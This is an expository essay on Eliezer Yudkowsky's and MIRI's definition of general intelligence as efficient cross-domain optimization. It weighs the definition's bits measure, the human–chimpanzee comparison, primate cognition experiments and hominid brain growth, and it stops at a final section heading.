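# Yudkowsky and MIRI on General Intelligence as Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization

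## What Yudkowsky means by intelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI researcher, best known for arguing that machines much smarter than people would probably wipe out humanity. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research group renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Much of what he and MIRI have written about the future of AI starts from his definition of intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization," the ability to steer the future toward preferred outcomes in many domains while using few resources.

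Yudkowsky proposes "efficient cross-domain optimization" as a definition of intelligence. He also makes the factual claim that humans outdo chimpanzees at many unrelated tasks because one set of mental abilities, a common core, underlies success at all of them. And he makes forecasts about AI, among them that a machine able to improve its own design could pass human ability quickly. Someone can accept the definition and reject the factual claim and the forecasts. A machine assembled from ten thousand unrelated specialist programs would count as intelligent under the definition if it did well in ten thousand domains using few resources, even though it had no common core. The claim about humans could also be true while AI advances slowly, because the speed depends on how much ability each increase in computing power or improvement in design adds.

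Yudkowsky worked the view out over more than two decades. "The Power of Intelligence" (2007) is a short essay for general readers. The definition itself dates from 2008, when he was posting almost daily on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. "Optimization and the Singularity", which he later retitled *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, applied the idea of optimization to the history of life. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, a post of 13 September, proposed a way to measure it. He refined the measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* late in October and followed it on 28 October with *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*. The most careful statement came five years later, from Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report for MIRI. In 2025 he and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds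 It, Everyone Dies*, and they take up the subject again in its online supplement, on a page titled *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*

### From the parts of a mind to its effects

Yudkowsky first described intelligence by its internal structure. "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", which he put online in 2002, presents it as a large system of specialised and interdependent processes, sorted into five levels from computer code and the senses up through concepts and thoughts to deliberation. He later wrote in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) that he had believed he was writing about AI when he was really writing about how the human mind evolved. A reader, Emil Gilliam, had pointed out at the time that the AI he had in mind looked a lot like his picture of a person. Yudkowsky replied then that a wholly alien mind might be possible in theory but was probably too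 difficult for human engineers to build, because they would not understand it as they put it together. He came to regard this as an excuse. The reasoning resembles that of someone who doesn't understand flight and so supposes that a flying machine needs feathers.

Yudkowsky says he used to think of natural selection and human intelligence as opposites. He changed his mind when he invented a physical effect for a science-fiction story. The effect forces a chosen outcome to happen, with no mind or evolution behind it. He looked for what the three had in common and found that each squeezes the future into a narrow region of possibilities. He preferred this wording to the more usual "achieving goals" because a goal already suggests somebody who wants something.

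Yudkowsky's 2002 paper described what intelligence is made of, but from 2008 he defined it by its results. Both accounts can be true. A definition by results leaves open how many parts produce them, so settling whether human abilities share a core requires evidence about humans.

### Steering, breadth and efficiency

Yudkowsky builds the definition by adding one condition at a time, and each new condition excludes something that the previous ones let in.

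Yudkowsky starts with optimization power, the ability to bring about outcomes that rank high in a preference ordering. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could steer a chessboard into positions it labelled as wins while Kasparov tried to steer it elsewhere. Such a process is distinctive because an observer can predict where it will end up without being able to predict how it will get there. If a friend drives you to the airport in a foreign city, you can predict that you will arrive at the airport, but not which turns your friend will take. Deep Blue's programmers could likewise expect it to win, but to predict its exact moves they would have had to play chess at least as well as it did.

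Optimization doesn't require a brain. Natural selection counts as an optimizer because it produces strings of DNA that copy themselves far better than a random string would. "Preference ordering" is therefore a technical term for a system's own ranking of outcomes, and for natural selection, that ranking is by reproductive fitness. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* cautions that neither people nor evolution has fully consistent preferences, so the description is approximate for both.

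In the comments under *Measuring Optimization Power*, Hanson observed that wealth and political power also let people reach unlikely goals, and asked what made intelligence different. Yudkowsky answered that he did not equate intelligence with raw optimization power in some arbitrary domain.

So he adds breadth to the definition. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can work out how to build what the other builds. A human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Breadth also separates people from Deep Blue, which could only play chess.

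Natural selection still qualifies at this point, since it has designed eyes, wings and immune systems. Yudkowsky excludes it, or at least ranks it far below people, by adding efficiency. He writes in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* that natural selection needs hundreds of generations to do anything and millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. Efficiency also resolves an objection from a reader of *Optimization*, who complained that if intelligence means the ability to shape the world, cutting off a man's limbs makes him stupid. Yudkowsky replied that the man loses power, and that if he can still shape the world as he wishes without limbs, he must be very intelligent.

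Yudkowsky suggests that human engineers are faster because they can think in abstractions about a range of designs at once. He presents this as a hypothesis about people, not as part of his definition of intelligence.

### Optimization power in bits

The first of these conditions has a mathematical form. Take all the outcomes that could have happened, and find the share that rank at least as high as the one that did. Then:

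optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes ranked at least as high as the one achieved ÷ all possible outcomes)

Suppose a process could end in any of 1,024 states, all counted equally. If it reaches the best one, the share of states that rank at least as high is 1/1,024, and the score is 10 bits. If it reaches the fourth best, the share is 4/1,024, or 1/256, and the score is 8 bits. Each extra bit halves the share, so a score of 20 bits means a share of about one in a million.

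The formula needs a ranking of the outcomes and a way of counting them, but not a measure of how much better one outcome is than the next. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, posted on 29 October 2008, Yudkowsky considers measuring intelligence by average utility, the numerical value a system attaches to what it gets. But multiplying all of a system's utilities by five, or adding three to each, leaves its choices unchanged, so the numbers of two systems with different wants cannot be compared. Ranking the outcomes avoids this problem. He rejects IQ tests as parochial, and imagines the Wright brothers trying to build an aeroplane with a "Fly-Q" test standardised on the average pigeon. He also rejects skill at chess, because he wants a definition that gives credit for creative solutions such as, in real life, plucking the opponent's queen off the board.

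A ranking invented after the fact would make any outcome look like a feat. If a coin is flipped 30 times and we then suppose that somebody wanted exactly the resulting string, chance has achieved 30 bits. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky guards against this by requiring that a statement of what a system wants and how powerful it is shorten the description of what it goes on to do. A coin that always lands heads fails this test, since "it always lands heads" is already as short as can be. One commenter found a gap in the reasoning from unlikely outcomes to an optimizer behind them. If any optimizer that might be present would exert at least 100 bits, then an outcome of 10 bits is evidence against there being one, even though chance alone does that well only once in 1,024 tries. The bits measure how unlikely an outcome would be without an optimizer, but the inference also depends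 on how likely it would be with one.

### Rare outcomes that are easy to reach

A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, whom Yudkowsky addresses as Toby, compared two tasks that each require a string of 10 million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ, so only all zeros or all ones will work. Finding one of these two strings among 2^10,000,000 possibilities counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization. In the second, the string must play as a nice-sounding song when a computer reads it as an MP3 file. Far more strings meet this requirement, so producing one counts as fewer bits of optimization. Yet the song is much harder to produce than the first string, which takes only a few lines of code.

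Shane Legg, a computer scientist who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, had made the point in general terms under *Optimization*. A tiny target in a huge space is trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly toward it, while a bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if nothing nearby indicates where it is.

Yudkowsky replied to Toby that the first task looks easy because the reader sees the solution at a glance, having invented the short program without noticing. A searcher who could only submit random strings and hear yes or no would find the two-string target harder than the song. That is correct, but as another commenter in the thread pointed out, it changes the task. If the tester graded each attempt from bad to good, and the searcher could learn from the grades, the identical bits would again be far easier than the song.

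In his reply to Legg, Yudkowsky distinguishes the effort a problem seems to take from the optimization power exerted in solving it and the intelligence used. Kasparov had to exert optimization power in every game, while Deep Blue's programmers worked once and could then win as many games as they liked by pressing a button. Kasparov should be compared with Deep Blue, not with its programmers, because the machine went on optimizing in every game however little they were doing.

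This justifies using bits to describe outcomes, but not using them "to quantify the power of a mind or mindlike process", which is what *Optimization* had proposed. Legg objected that a very simple algorithm on modest hardware can get a massive score, though nobody would call it a powerful mind. Yudkowsky came close to agreeing when he allowed that optimization might not be interesting until it has to work across several domains, or in unknown ones. The definition then depends mainly on breadth and efficiency, for which there is no formula.

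The score also depends on how one counts outcomes. Another commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* noted that real outcomes do not come in separate, equal pieces, so somebody has to choose a measure, which is a rule for how much weight each region of possibility gets. In chess, if win, draw and loss count as three equal outcomes, beating Kasparov is worth about 1.6 bits. If they are weighted by how often a player making random moves would get each result against him, a win is astronomically rare and its score is enormous. The score can also rise without the task getting much harder to program. If the goal is 100 million identical bits instead of 10 million, the score is ten times higher, but the program hardly changes.

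In his exchange with Legg, Yudkowsky suggested fixing the measure by giving more weight to the solutions a searcher would try first, so that obvious solutions count for few bits. But what is obvious depends on who is looking. Yudkowsky recognized this and warned that adjusting the measure this way means "bringing your own intelligence into the problem".

### Dividing by resources

Yudkowsky first proposed measuring efficiency by dividing optimization power by the resources used. Hanson objected that this "makes little sense". He recommended the economist's production function, which describes a system's output on a task as a function of all its inputs and features, and so shows how output changes with each input.

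In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky responds by conceding that dividing optimization by the resources used is "very naive". In his example, one mind achieves 40 bits of optimization with a trillion computing operations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both score 40 bits per trillion operations, but the second is probably much better designed.

Comparison with blind guessing shows how much better it could be. Guessing reaches 40 bits after about a trillion guesses, because 2^40 is about 1.1 trillion. If each guess takes one operation, the first mind does no better than chance. Each doubling of the guesses adds only one bit, so reaching 80 bits would take about a trillion trillion guesses. Dividing bits by operations hides this, because bits are logarithms and operations are not. Division also makes Toby's example worse, because a loop that prints ten million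 zeros scores about one bit for every bit it prints, billions of times more than either mind.

Yudkowsky also proposed counting the optimization that went into making a system instead of the resources it uses to run, an alternative mentioned in the summary of *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* on the site LessWrong. Deep Blue's programmers' work would then count against it. The whole of human evolution would presumably count against the human brain too, which is awkward for a definition meant to rank people above natural selection.

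Yudkowsky did not accept Hanson's replacement either. He pointed out that a rate of change is also a ratio, of extra output to extra input. His main complaint was that using a production function meant assuming what he hoped to find out. He wanted to recognise intelligence by watching a system, without assuming what it wants, and to compare systems that want different things. Seeing how a mind allocates its resources is not enough to tell whether the allocation is clever or stupid. He added that division suits interchangeable goods, and information is mostly not interchangeable, since two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. Economists get around this with market prices, but a price reflects the judgement of whoever does the valuing, so an economy's own prices cannot be taken for granted when measuring how smart the entire economy is.

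Yudkowsky allowed that his definition might give only a partial ordering, a ranking in which some pairs have no order. One system ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, or as well with fewer. If it does better but uses more, the two may be unranked. A partial ordering is enough for the comparison he cared about most, between human engineers and evolution, because he compared them with equal resources. He argued that engineers given 3.85 billion years and as many trials as evolution had would produce things overwhelmingly superior to biology. But a partial ordering does not justify statements such as "twice as intelligent", or plotting intelligence as a curve over time.

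### Breadth without a formula

Legg had meanwhile worked on breadth, which Yudkowsky left informal. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected experts' informal definitions of human intelligence, extracted their common features and turned them into a mathematical measure for machines. In their summary, intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formula adds up an agent's expected reward in every environment that a computer could simulate, and gives more weight to environments with shorter descriptions. This gives breadth an exact meaning, and a program that can only print zeros would score badly. Nobody can compute the score, however, because there is no general method for finding the shortest description of an environment. The measure also leaves out efficiency, Yudkowsky's final condition, because it doesn't count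 how much computing the agent does. Yudkowsky described their definition, along with a couple of others by AI researchers, as about as close to his own as one could get without counting bits. Toby thought Yudkowsky's version was no more precise than theirs, and it is plainly less precise about breadth.

By 2013 Yudkowsky was wary of using the definition for forecasts. He writes that he had invented it for other purposes and that it "might not be apt" for reasoning about an intelligence explosion, the scenario in which machines design ever smarter machines. The problem is that historians and biologists can observe brain sizes, tools and economic growth, but none of these corresponds very directly to how narrow a target some search process hit. He compares this to early scientists asking why fire is hot. They did better to point at the bright stuff coming out of the burning sticks than to define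 fire as the release of phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, because such a definition assumes an answer. For the same reason, when posing the question, he let "intelligence" mean whatever it is in brains that can play chess, price bonds and figure out gravity.

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares also acknowledge that there is not yet a "mature formal theory" of generality. They consider one intelligence more general than another if it predicts and steers in a wider range of environments, but they cannot quantify environments and challenges in a way that would make this a formal definition. They treat generality as a matter of degree, and hold that even humans are far from being able to learn everything.

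They also shift the emphasis from what a system can do to what it can learn. In their example, two people are new to a town. Alice memorises a route to the shop and another to the office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her own routes, but Beth can drive anywhere, avoid the rush-hour traffic, or even help design the streets of another town. This changes the idea of breadth. The machine made of ten thousand specialist programs would satisfy the 2013 definition, but it would hardly count as general by the 2025 standard because, like Alice, it has only a collection of separate skills. Yudkowsky and Soares go on to suggest that some "mental gears" can be reused in many different situations. Here they move from a definition to a claim about how minds like ours work, and the most obvious way to test it is to compare people with their nearest living relatives.

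## Does the gap between humans and chimpanzees show one shared capacity?

Yudkowsky's evidence for a common core is the variety of things that people can do and chimpanzees cannot. In MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*, he writes that "one trick cured smallpox and built airplanes and cultivated wheat and tamed fire." He later set out the reasoning more fully, and it comes to this:

1. Humans learn a great many unrelated skills far better than chimpanzees do, from forging steel to proving theorems.
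2. Our distant ancestors did almost none of these things, so natural selection cannot have given us a separate instinct for each.
3. The tasks must therefore have some mental work in common, and humans must be better at that work than chimpanzees.

In the essay, Yudkowsky elaborates on the second step by imagining an observer five million years ago. The observer is sure that creatures with soft fingers will never work steel, because their bodies can't get hot enough to melt metal, and will never alter DNA, because their fingers are far too big. Evolution could not have prepared humans for either task.

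The third step is less intuitive, because the tasks look so different. Yudkowsky imagines an ancient Greek who knows nothing about the brain and sees little in common between a ship's captain and a smith, since most of what a captain knows about ships is useless at an anvil. Even someone who has learned to fight with a spear can't yet fight with a sword and shield. Some neuroscience makes these four skills look more alike. They all require correcting movements in real time, which many neuroscientists think is the job of the cerebellum, and organising small actions into longer sequences, which may be a job of the cerebral cortex. If people have larger or better versions of both structures, they could be better than chimpanzees at all four skills without an instinct for any of them. Yudkowsky calls this account hugely oversimplified and means it only to show what kind of explanation he expects.

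He also argues that we probably underestimate how much tasks share. Learning about the brain made the Greek's four skills look more alike, so learning more would presumably do the same, and we should adjust our beliefs now. This argument works only if discoveries about the brain all make tasks look more alike. But Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) note in *The evolution of general intelligence* that researchers have also found specialised mechanisms throughout human thought, perhaps even in logical inference. Yudkowsky also warns that arguing about people's psychology can't replace data.

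### How much the claim includes

Yudkowsky's careful version doesn't require a single mechanism, although the phrase "one trick" suggests one. He allows for new mental algorithms, improvements to old ones, bigger brains and other resources, and he says that nobody knows how many factors there are. Together, they only have to improve performance on problems that many tasks share.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that humans differ from chimpanzees in having "significantly more generally applicable intelligence", not perfect generality. People learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, though calculus is objectively the simpler problem, and nobody can recover a long random string from its secure cryptographic hash, which is designed to be impossible to reverse. He considers it a fallacy to conclude from such limits that human breadth needs no explanation. He also distinguishes breadth from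 overall ability, since a mind without our inherited talents for throwing stones and outwitting rivals might be weaker than ours and still learn a very wide range of things.

Such a modest claim is hard to refute, since the factors could include language or a talent for learning from other people. Yudkowsky and his critics therefore disagree mainly about how much of the gap comes from better thinking by individual brains and how much comes from knowledge that people pass on.

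### Why the g factor is little help

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman found that pupils' scores in French and English correlated at 0.67, and that a general score inferred from all the tests correlated at 0.88 with French. Psychologists call this general factor *g*. According to Burkart and colleagues, it typically explains around 40% of the variation in people's test performance.

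Yudkowsky treats *g* as weak evidence for general intelligence, reasoning that without general intelligence there would probably be no IQ. He and Hanson debated the future of AI in 2011, and *Debating Yudkowsky* (Hanson, 2011) lists "a strong common IQ factor" as one of six reasons Yudkowsky gave for expecting powerful discoveries about how to design minds. But Yudkowsky puts much more weight on the comparison with chimpanzees, because *g* describes differences among people and he wants to explain a difference between species. His joke about a "Fly-Q" test for pigeons applies here too, since ranking pigeons doesn't explain how birds stay in the air.

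He is right that the two questions are separate. If everyone had exactly the same capacity for language, it might account for the entire gap between us and chimpanzees but would contribute nothing to *g*, which reflects only what varies from person to person. *g* could also exist without any single underlying ability. Burkart and colleagues describe a model in which mental processes start out independent and become correlated because they help each other develop. Hanson suggests that abilities might be correlated because people with different talents tend to marry each other, or because brains differ in some general chemical resource.

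Yudkowsky relies on a pattern across species: the ability to land probes on Mars goes together with the ability to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. But only humans can do either, so the pattern rests on a single observation, and any trait unique to humans would fit it equally well. The philosopher Joseph Heath, in *Harari vs. Henrich*, lists language, large-scale cooperation and cumulative culture alongside intelligence as distinctively human, and says that nobody really knows how any of them evolved.

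### Culture as a rival explanation

Hanson thinks the key human advantage was the ability to accumulate insights through culture. Chimpanzees have some culture, but language made ours more precise and easier to pass on, and free hands and wider ranges gave us more use for it. He believes culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough of it. Humans passed that point and chimpanzees did not, so a large difference in what the two species achieve needn't reflect a large difference in how their brains work.

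Yudkowsky had objected that chimpanzees cannot work as scientists even in a human society, where they have access to human culture. Hanson answered that people with low IQs can't work at the top levels of society either, and that we have no reason to think their brains lack a special design feature. He also argued that chimpanzees don't do simple jobs because, like most animals, they refuse to take orders. That may explain why people don't employ chimpanzees, but one that did take orders might still be unable to learn algebra.

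The AI researcher Quintin Pope gives a later version of the cultural explanation in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), a reply to people who expect AI to become far more capable all at once, as humans supposedly did. In most species, what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only genetic changes reach the next generation. Culture lets humans pass on some of what they learn. Pope assumes that a brain makes two small updates per second, or roughly 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives them, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than evolution. On his account, human breadth came from widening the "training data" that each generation learns from, not from a small change to the brain.

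The figure of 100,000 is only illustrative, because it assumes that one update in a brain is worth at least as much as one generation of natural selection. Pope supports this by arguing that the brain probably learns more efficiently than evolution does, but he doesn't measure either. His account is better at explaining why progress was fast once culture began to accumulate than why culture accumulated only in humans. The young of many other species learn from their parents, but none of those species has built a civilisation. Hanson's threshold would explain this, but then something must have carried humans over it. If it was a better brain, the cultural explanation depends on the kind of difference between brains that it was supposed to replace.

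Yudkowsky's 2013 report addresses the same problem through objections and replies. He first concedes that humans far outnumber chimpanzees and communicate much better. Since our total success is known, the more of it we attribute to numbers and writing, the less we can attribute to better brains. He replies that culture and intelligence depend on each other. Even with a device that transferred skills directly from one brain to another, he argues, chimpanzees would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years.

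This reply weakens the comparison with a portfolio. If human achievements require both a capable brain and a way to pass on knowledge, removing either would eliminate most of the gap, so there may be no correct way to divide the credit between them. But Yudkowsky offers the chimpanzees' failure at algebra as a plausible guess, and no experiment supports it.

### Have humans already crossed the last threshold?

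Even if better brains made culture possible, the benefit might have been a one-time gain. A species can cross the threshold to accumulating knowledge only once, so a mind smarter than ours might not gain as large an advantage over us as we gained over chimpanzees. Yudkowsky answers that we may be only 1% of the way past the threshold. People can talk, but they can't copy a complete skill from one head to another, or make thousands of Einsteins who share thoughts directly.

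He then gives the best argument against his own answer. If a civilisation's achievements depend on the most thinking it can accumulate, going from no accumulation to 1% might matter far more than going from 1% to 99%. A thousand individuals who pass on a little of what they learn could outdo a hundred million who pass on nothing, but a thousand perfect communicators might still lose to a hundred million who pass on 1%. He replies with the example of the printing press, which was followed by gains that seem larger than those from speech or writing. If so, better communication was still bringing large gains long after people began to accumulate knowledge. But printing did not change human brains, so the example also supports Hanson's view that the spread of knowledge explains most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees.

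A similar argument appears in Greg Egan's science-fiction novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002), in which a "General Intelligence Theorem" holds that a human-level mind can think about anything thinkable, so no superintelligence is possible. Yudkowsky traces the idea to the Church–Turing thesis in computer science. With enough time and memory, a universal computer can simulate any other computer, and apparently anything that obeys the laws of physics. By analogy, a human mind could work through anything that a greater mind could.

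Yudkowsky replies that many people have tried and failed to learn linear algebra, and that some probably never could. If such a person were immortal and never got bored, they could simulate the mathematician John von Neumann's brain by hand on an endless paper tape. The tape would contain an understanding of linear algebra that the person writing on it still lacked. In theory, an immortal mouse could do the same. Being able to simulate a thought step by step is therefore different from having a brain that can represent it.

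This is a good answer to Egan's theorem, since it shows that passing the theoretical threshold guarantees very little understanding. It doesn't show how much a mind would gain by understanding more than the ablest humans do. Yudkowsky considers whether human-level abstraction is enough to understand everything useful in physics. He admits that we seem able to understand every future technology we can imagine, but we would have trouble imagining the ones we couldn't understand. He thinks humans have crossed real thresholds, but that such a young species is unlikely to have crossed them all, particularly since we can already name abilities we lack, such as rewriting our own mental code.

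### The same tests for apes and toddlers

One way to separate culture from individual ability is to test children before culture has taught them much. For *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries in Africa and a care centre in Indonesia, and testing took three to five hours per participant. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking hidden food, comparing quantities and choosing tools. The other six concerned social skills, such as following someone's gaze and learning by watching.

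The researchers tested two predictions. If humans have more general intelligence, the children should beat the apes by a similar amount on both kinds of task. If humans instead have special skills for learning from others, which later help them acquire everything else, small children should be ahead only on the social tasks. The averages matched the second prediction. This table gives the percentage of correct responses overall and on some individual tasks.

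| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Tracking a reward that moves out of sight | 79 | 64 | 60 |
| Finding a reward after it changes location | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Working out from a noise where the reward is | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
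| Understanding cues to a hidden reward | 84 | 63 | 65 |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

The averages depend heavily on two tasks. The task of solving a problem after a demonstration had only three trials but makes up a third of the social score, and without it the children's lead over chimpanzees on social tasks falls from 38 percentage points to 20. The stick task had only one trial, and without it the children would lead by about five points on physical tasks too. The children also did better than both ape species on the other three tasks about cause and effect. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the distinctive human ability may be understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's intentions as a special case. That would be the kind of shared capacity Yudkowsky has in mind, although the researchers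 think it plausible that it evolved first for understanding other minds.

The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the toddlers were matching much more mature animals at physical reasoning. Children go on to do far better, but the experiment cannot show whether this is because they absorb their culture or because their brains mature. The result is evidence against the idea that humans are better at everything by the same amount from the start, but it is much weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's claim, which is about what people can learn.

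### What the tests measure

Later studies make the tie on physical tasks harder to interpret. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, tested 18 macaques and baboons and found that they did about as well as the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reports much the same for ravens, and notes that earlier results for bonobos were similar to those for chimpanzees. If monkeys, ravens and chimpanzees all score alike, the tests may be too crude to detect differences in physical reasoning, and the tie between children and chimpanzees is weaker evidence that they reason equally well. The tests can detect some differences, though, since chimpanzees did better than orangutans.

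A low score may also mean that the task didn't suit the animal. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* (2022) describes a version of the battery in which 37 parrots of four species often did no better than chance, even though the same species had done well in earlier studies. Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart (2020), in *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, report that chimpanzees did better at choosing between objects when an experimenter's cues were competitive instead of cooperative. This matters especially for the social tasks, because the children dealt with an adult of their own species and the apes did not. Herrmann and colleagues answer that earlier studies using these tasks found no significant effect of using a human partner. The scores do at least seem stable. When other researchers retested some of the chimpanzees on 13 of the tasks two years later, the chimpanzees'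 overall performance had changed little.

### General intelligence in other animals

If other animals have some general intelligence, the human version might be an enlarged form of an older capacity. Burkart and colleagues reviewed the evidence, using "general intelligence" to mean reasoning and flexible behaviour. They contrast this with the behaviour of a digging wasp that measures a hole before placing a larva and its prey inside. If something interrupts the wasp at any point, it restarts the whole routine.

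They found that studies of rodents and primates are consistent with general intelligence. Individuals that do well on one task tend to do well on others, and in rodents, further tests increasingly suggest that this pattern reflects reasoning and flexibility. Researchers have hardly begun to run such tests on primates. Schubiger and colleagues describe the primate evidence as mixed, since some studies found signs of a *g* factor in tamarins, chimpanzees and orangutans, but several others found none.

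Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) object in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* that general intelligence in this sense is "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". Arden and Zietsch (2017) make a related objection in their title, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. Both objections support Yudkowsky's decision not to base his argument on *g*, in either animals or people.

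Comparisons between whole species are more relevant to Yudkowsky's argument. Schubiger and colleagues report that primate species with larger brains tend to score higher across a range of tasks, with lemurs and lorises at the bottom and great apes near the top. This suggests that broadly useful ability comes in degrees and existed long before humans, but it cannot show whether increasing that ability was enough to produce human achievements.

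Burkart and colleagues also question whether general intelligence and culture are competing explanations. They think the evidence best supports the view that young animals build their skills with help from others, so intelligence develops partly through social learning. Some specialised skills are inborn, while others begin as slow, general learning and become automatic with practice. A smith's skill would be the second kind. People in different trades might then share a capacity to acquire specialised skills, though the finished skills could have little in common.

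### How far a single case can go

In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2014) suspected that generalists might be far less effective than specialists. A commenter asked why evolution had not already produced specialists in jobs that humans now do, such as chemical engineering. Armstrong replied that a little understanding and planning may go a long way, and that human societies took a long time to build up their present power. He thus concedes that some general ability made the difference, but attributes most of human power to accumulated knowledge.

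Humans can't plausibly have separate instincts for steelmaking, algebra and spaceflight, so their success in these fields must have some shared cause. But the comparison with chimpanzees doesn't show that this cause is a single capacity. The experiments with children fit better with several widely useful abilities that probably strengthen each other, including learning from others and reasoning about hidden causes. It is still unclear whether those two are really the same ability.

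More tests on living apes may not settle how much reasoning and language each contributed to the gap. No living species combines human reasoning with a chimpanzee's means of communication, or human language with a chimpanzee's reasoning, so we cannot see how far either ability would have got without the other. Our extinct relatives are the closest we have to such intermediate cases.

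## What human evolution says about gains in intelligence

Yudkowsky uses fossils to ask how hard it is to make a mind more intelligent, whatever intelligence consists of. If each improvement were much harder to find than the last, a machine that redesigned itself would soon stall. He thinks our ancestry shows that improvements did not get much harder, at least up to the human level. Fossils can't show how much reasoning and language each contributed to human success, since skulls and stone tools reveal little about either.

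Yudkowsky first made the argument in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*. People often asked him what would happen if an AI needed exponentially more rewriting for each equal step in ability. He answered that natural selection had exerted "roughly constant optimization power" on our ancestors without needing exponentially more time for each step toward humans. If each step had taken ten times as much work as the one before, then under constant selection a first step of 100,000 years would have been followed by steps of one million and ten million years. The third step alone would have taken longer than the time since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

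The argument assumes that selection was roughly constant and that equal periods brought roughly equal gains. Yudkowsky dropped the first assumption in 2013. The second is hard to check because nobody can test the intelligence of an extinct species, and much of the argument therefore relies on brain size instead.

### Why brains grew

In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky starts from the fact that the human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, which other organs could use instead. If an extra calorie helped an animal reproduce more when used by the immune system than by the brain, selection would favour animals that sent it to the immune system. Over time, the last calorie used by each organ should contribute roughly equally to reproduction.

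Now suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy. If the animal already thinks well enough to outwit a deer, more thinking is worth little, and selection should favour a smaller brain that does the same work with less energy. But the brains of hominids (humans and their extinct relatives) grew, and Yudkowsky infers that better brain design raised the value of having more brain. Similarly, when lighting becomes more efficient, people whose rooms are already bright enough spend less on it, but others may spend more because the same money now buys more light. Economists call this increase the Jevons paradox.

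This gives a direction but not a quantity. In *New report*, his announcement of the paper, Yudkowsky warns against treating brain growth as "direct evidence about an intelligence scaling factor". He thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in design, because selection can change the size of an organ quickly. If enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early upright-walking relative, had been enough to produce a human, it would probably have happened much sooner. He draws only a loose numerical limit from the growth. Becoming human did not take a hundred times as much brain, so equal gains in intelligence do not always require exponentially more hardware.

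How much larger a human brain is than a chimpanzee's depends on what one measures. Yudkowsky gives the ratio as four in the 2013 report and as three in his article *general intelligence*. Three is closer for volume. The University of Texas Medical Branch puts the human brain at 1,400 cubic centimetres, three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Four fits the area of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. According to Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence*, a flattened human cortex would cover four sheets of typing paper, and a chimpanzee's would cover one. Both ratios are far below a hundred, so the difference between them doesn't affect the argument. Bigger bodies don't explain much of the growth. Brain size in mammals generally rises with about the ¾ power of body mass, as Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* reports, so a body 50% heavier should have a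 brain only about a third larger.

A more serious rival explanation is that human brains may have grown because more calories became available, with little change in design. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues in *The human advantage* that the human brain follows the same building rules as other primate brains and stands out for its number of neurons. On her account, other apes can't get enough calories to support a brain as large as the primate trend predicts, while our ancestors escaped this limit by using tools and cooking their food. Even so, selection would not have favoured using the new calories for neurons unless extra neurons were useful. Yudkowsky can therefore still conclude that larger brains brought benefits, but he can't conclude from growth alone that better design caused it.

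Other evidence suggests that design did matter. The encyclopedia article *Evolution of human intelligence* describes *Homo floresiensis*, a small species from the Indonesian island of Flores. Its brain of about 380 cubic centimetres would be small for a chimpanzee, yet it apparently made tools as sophisticated as those of *Homo erectus*, whose brain was about three times as large. If design made the difference, the reason was probably not an oversized frontal cortex, which people often credit with planning and reasoning. Scientific American's *Gorillas Agree* describes an analysis of five data sets in which Barton and Venditti found that this region is no larger in humans than expected from the rest of the brain.

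Brain growth also seems to have stopped. Neanderthal brains reached about 1,500 cubic centimetres, more than the average today. Difficult births may limit the size of a baby's head, but Yudkowsky doubts that this is the whole explanation, since some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survive. He concludes that recent selection for larger brains has not been strong, and allows that the benefits of larger brains or more thinking may have levelled off. His evidence for high returns therefore covers most of human evolution, but not the most recent part.

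### How long each step took

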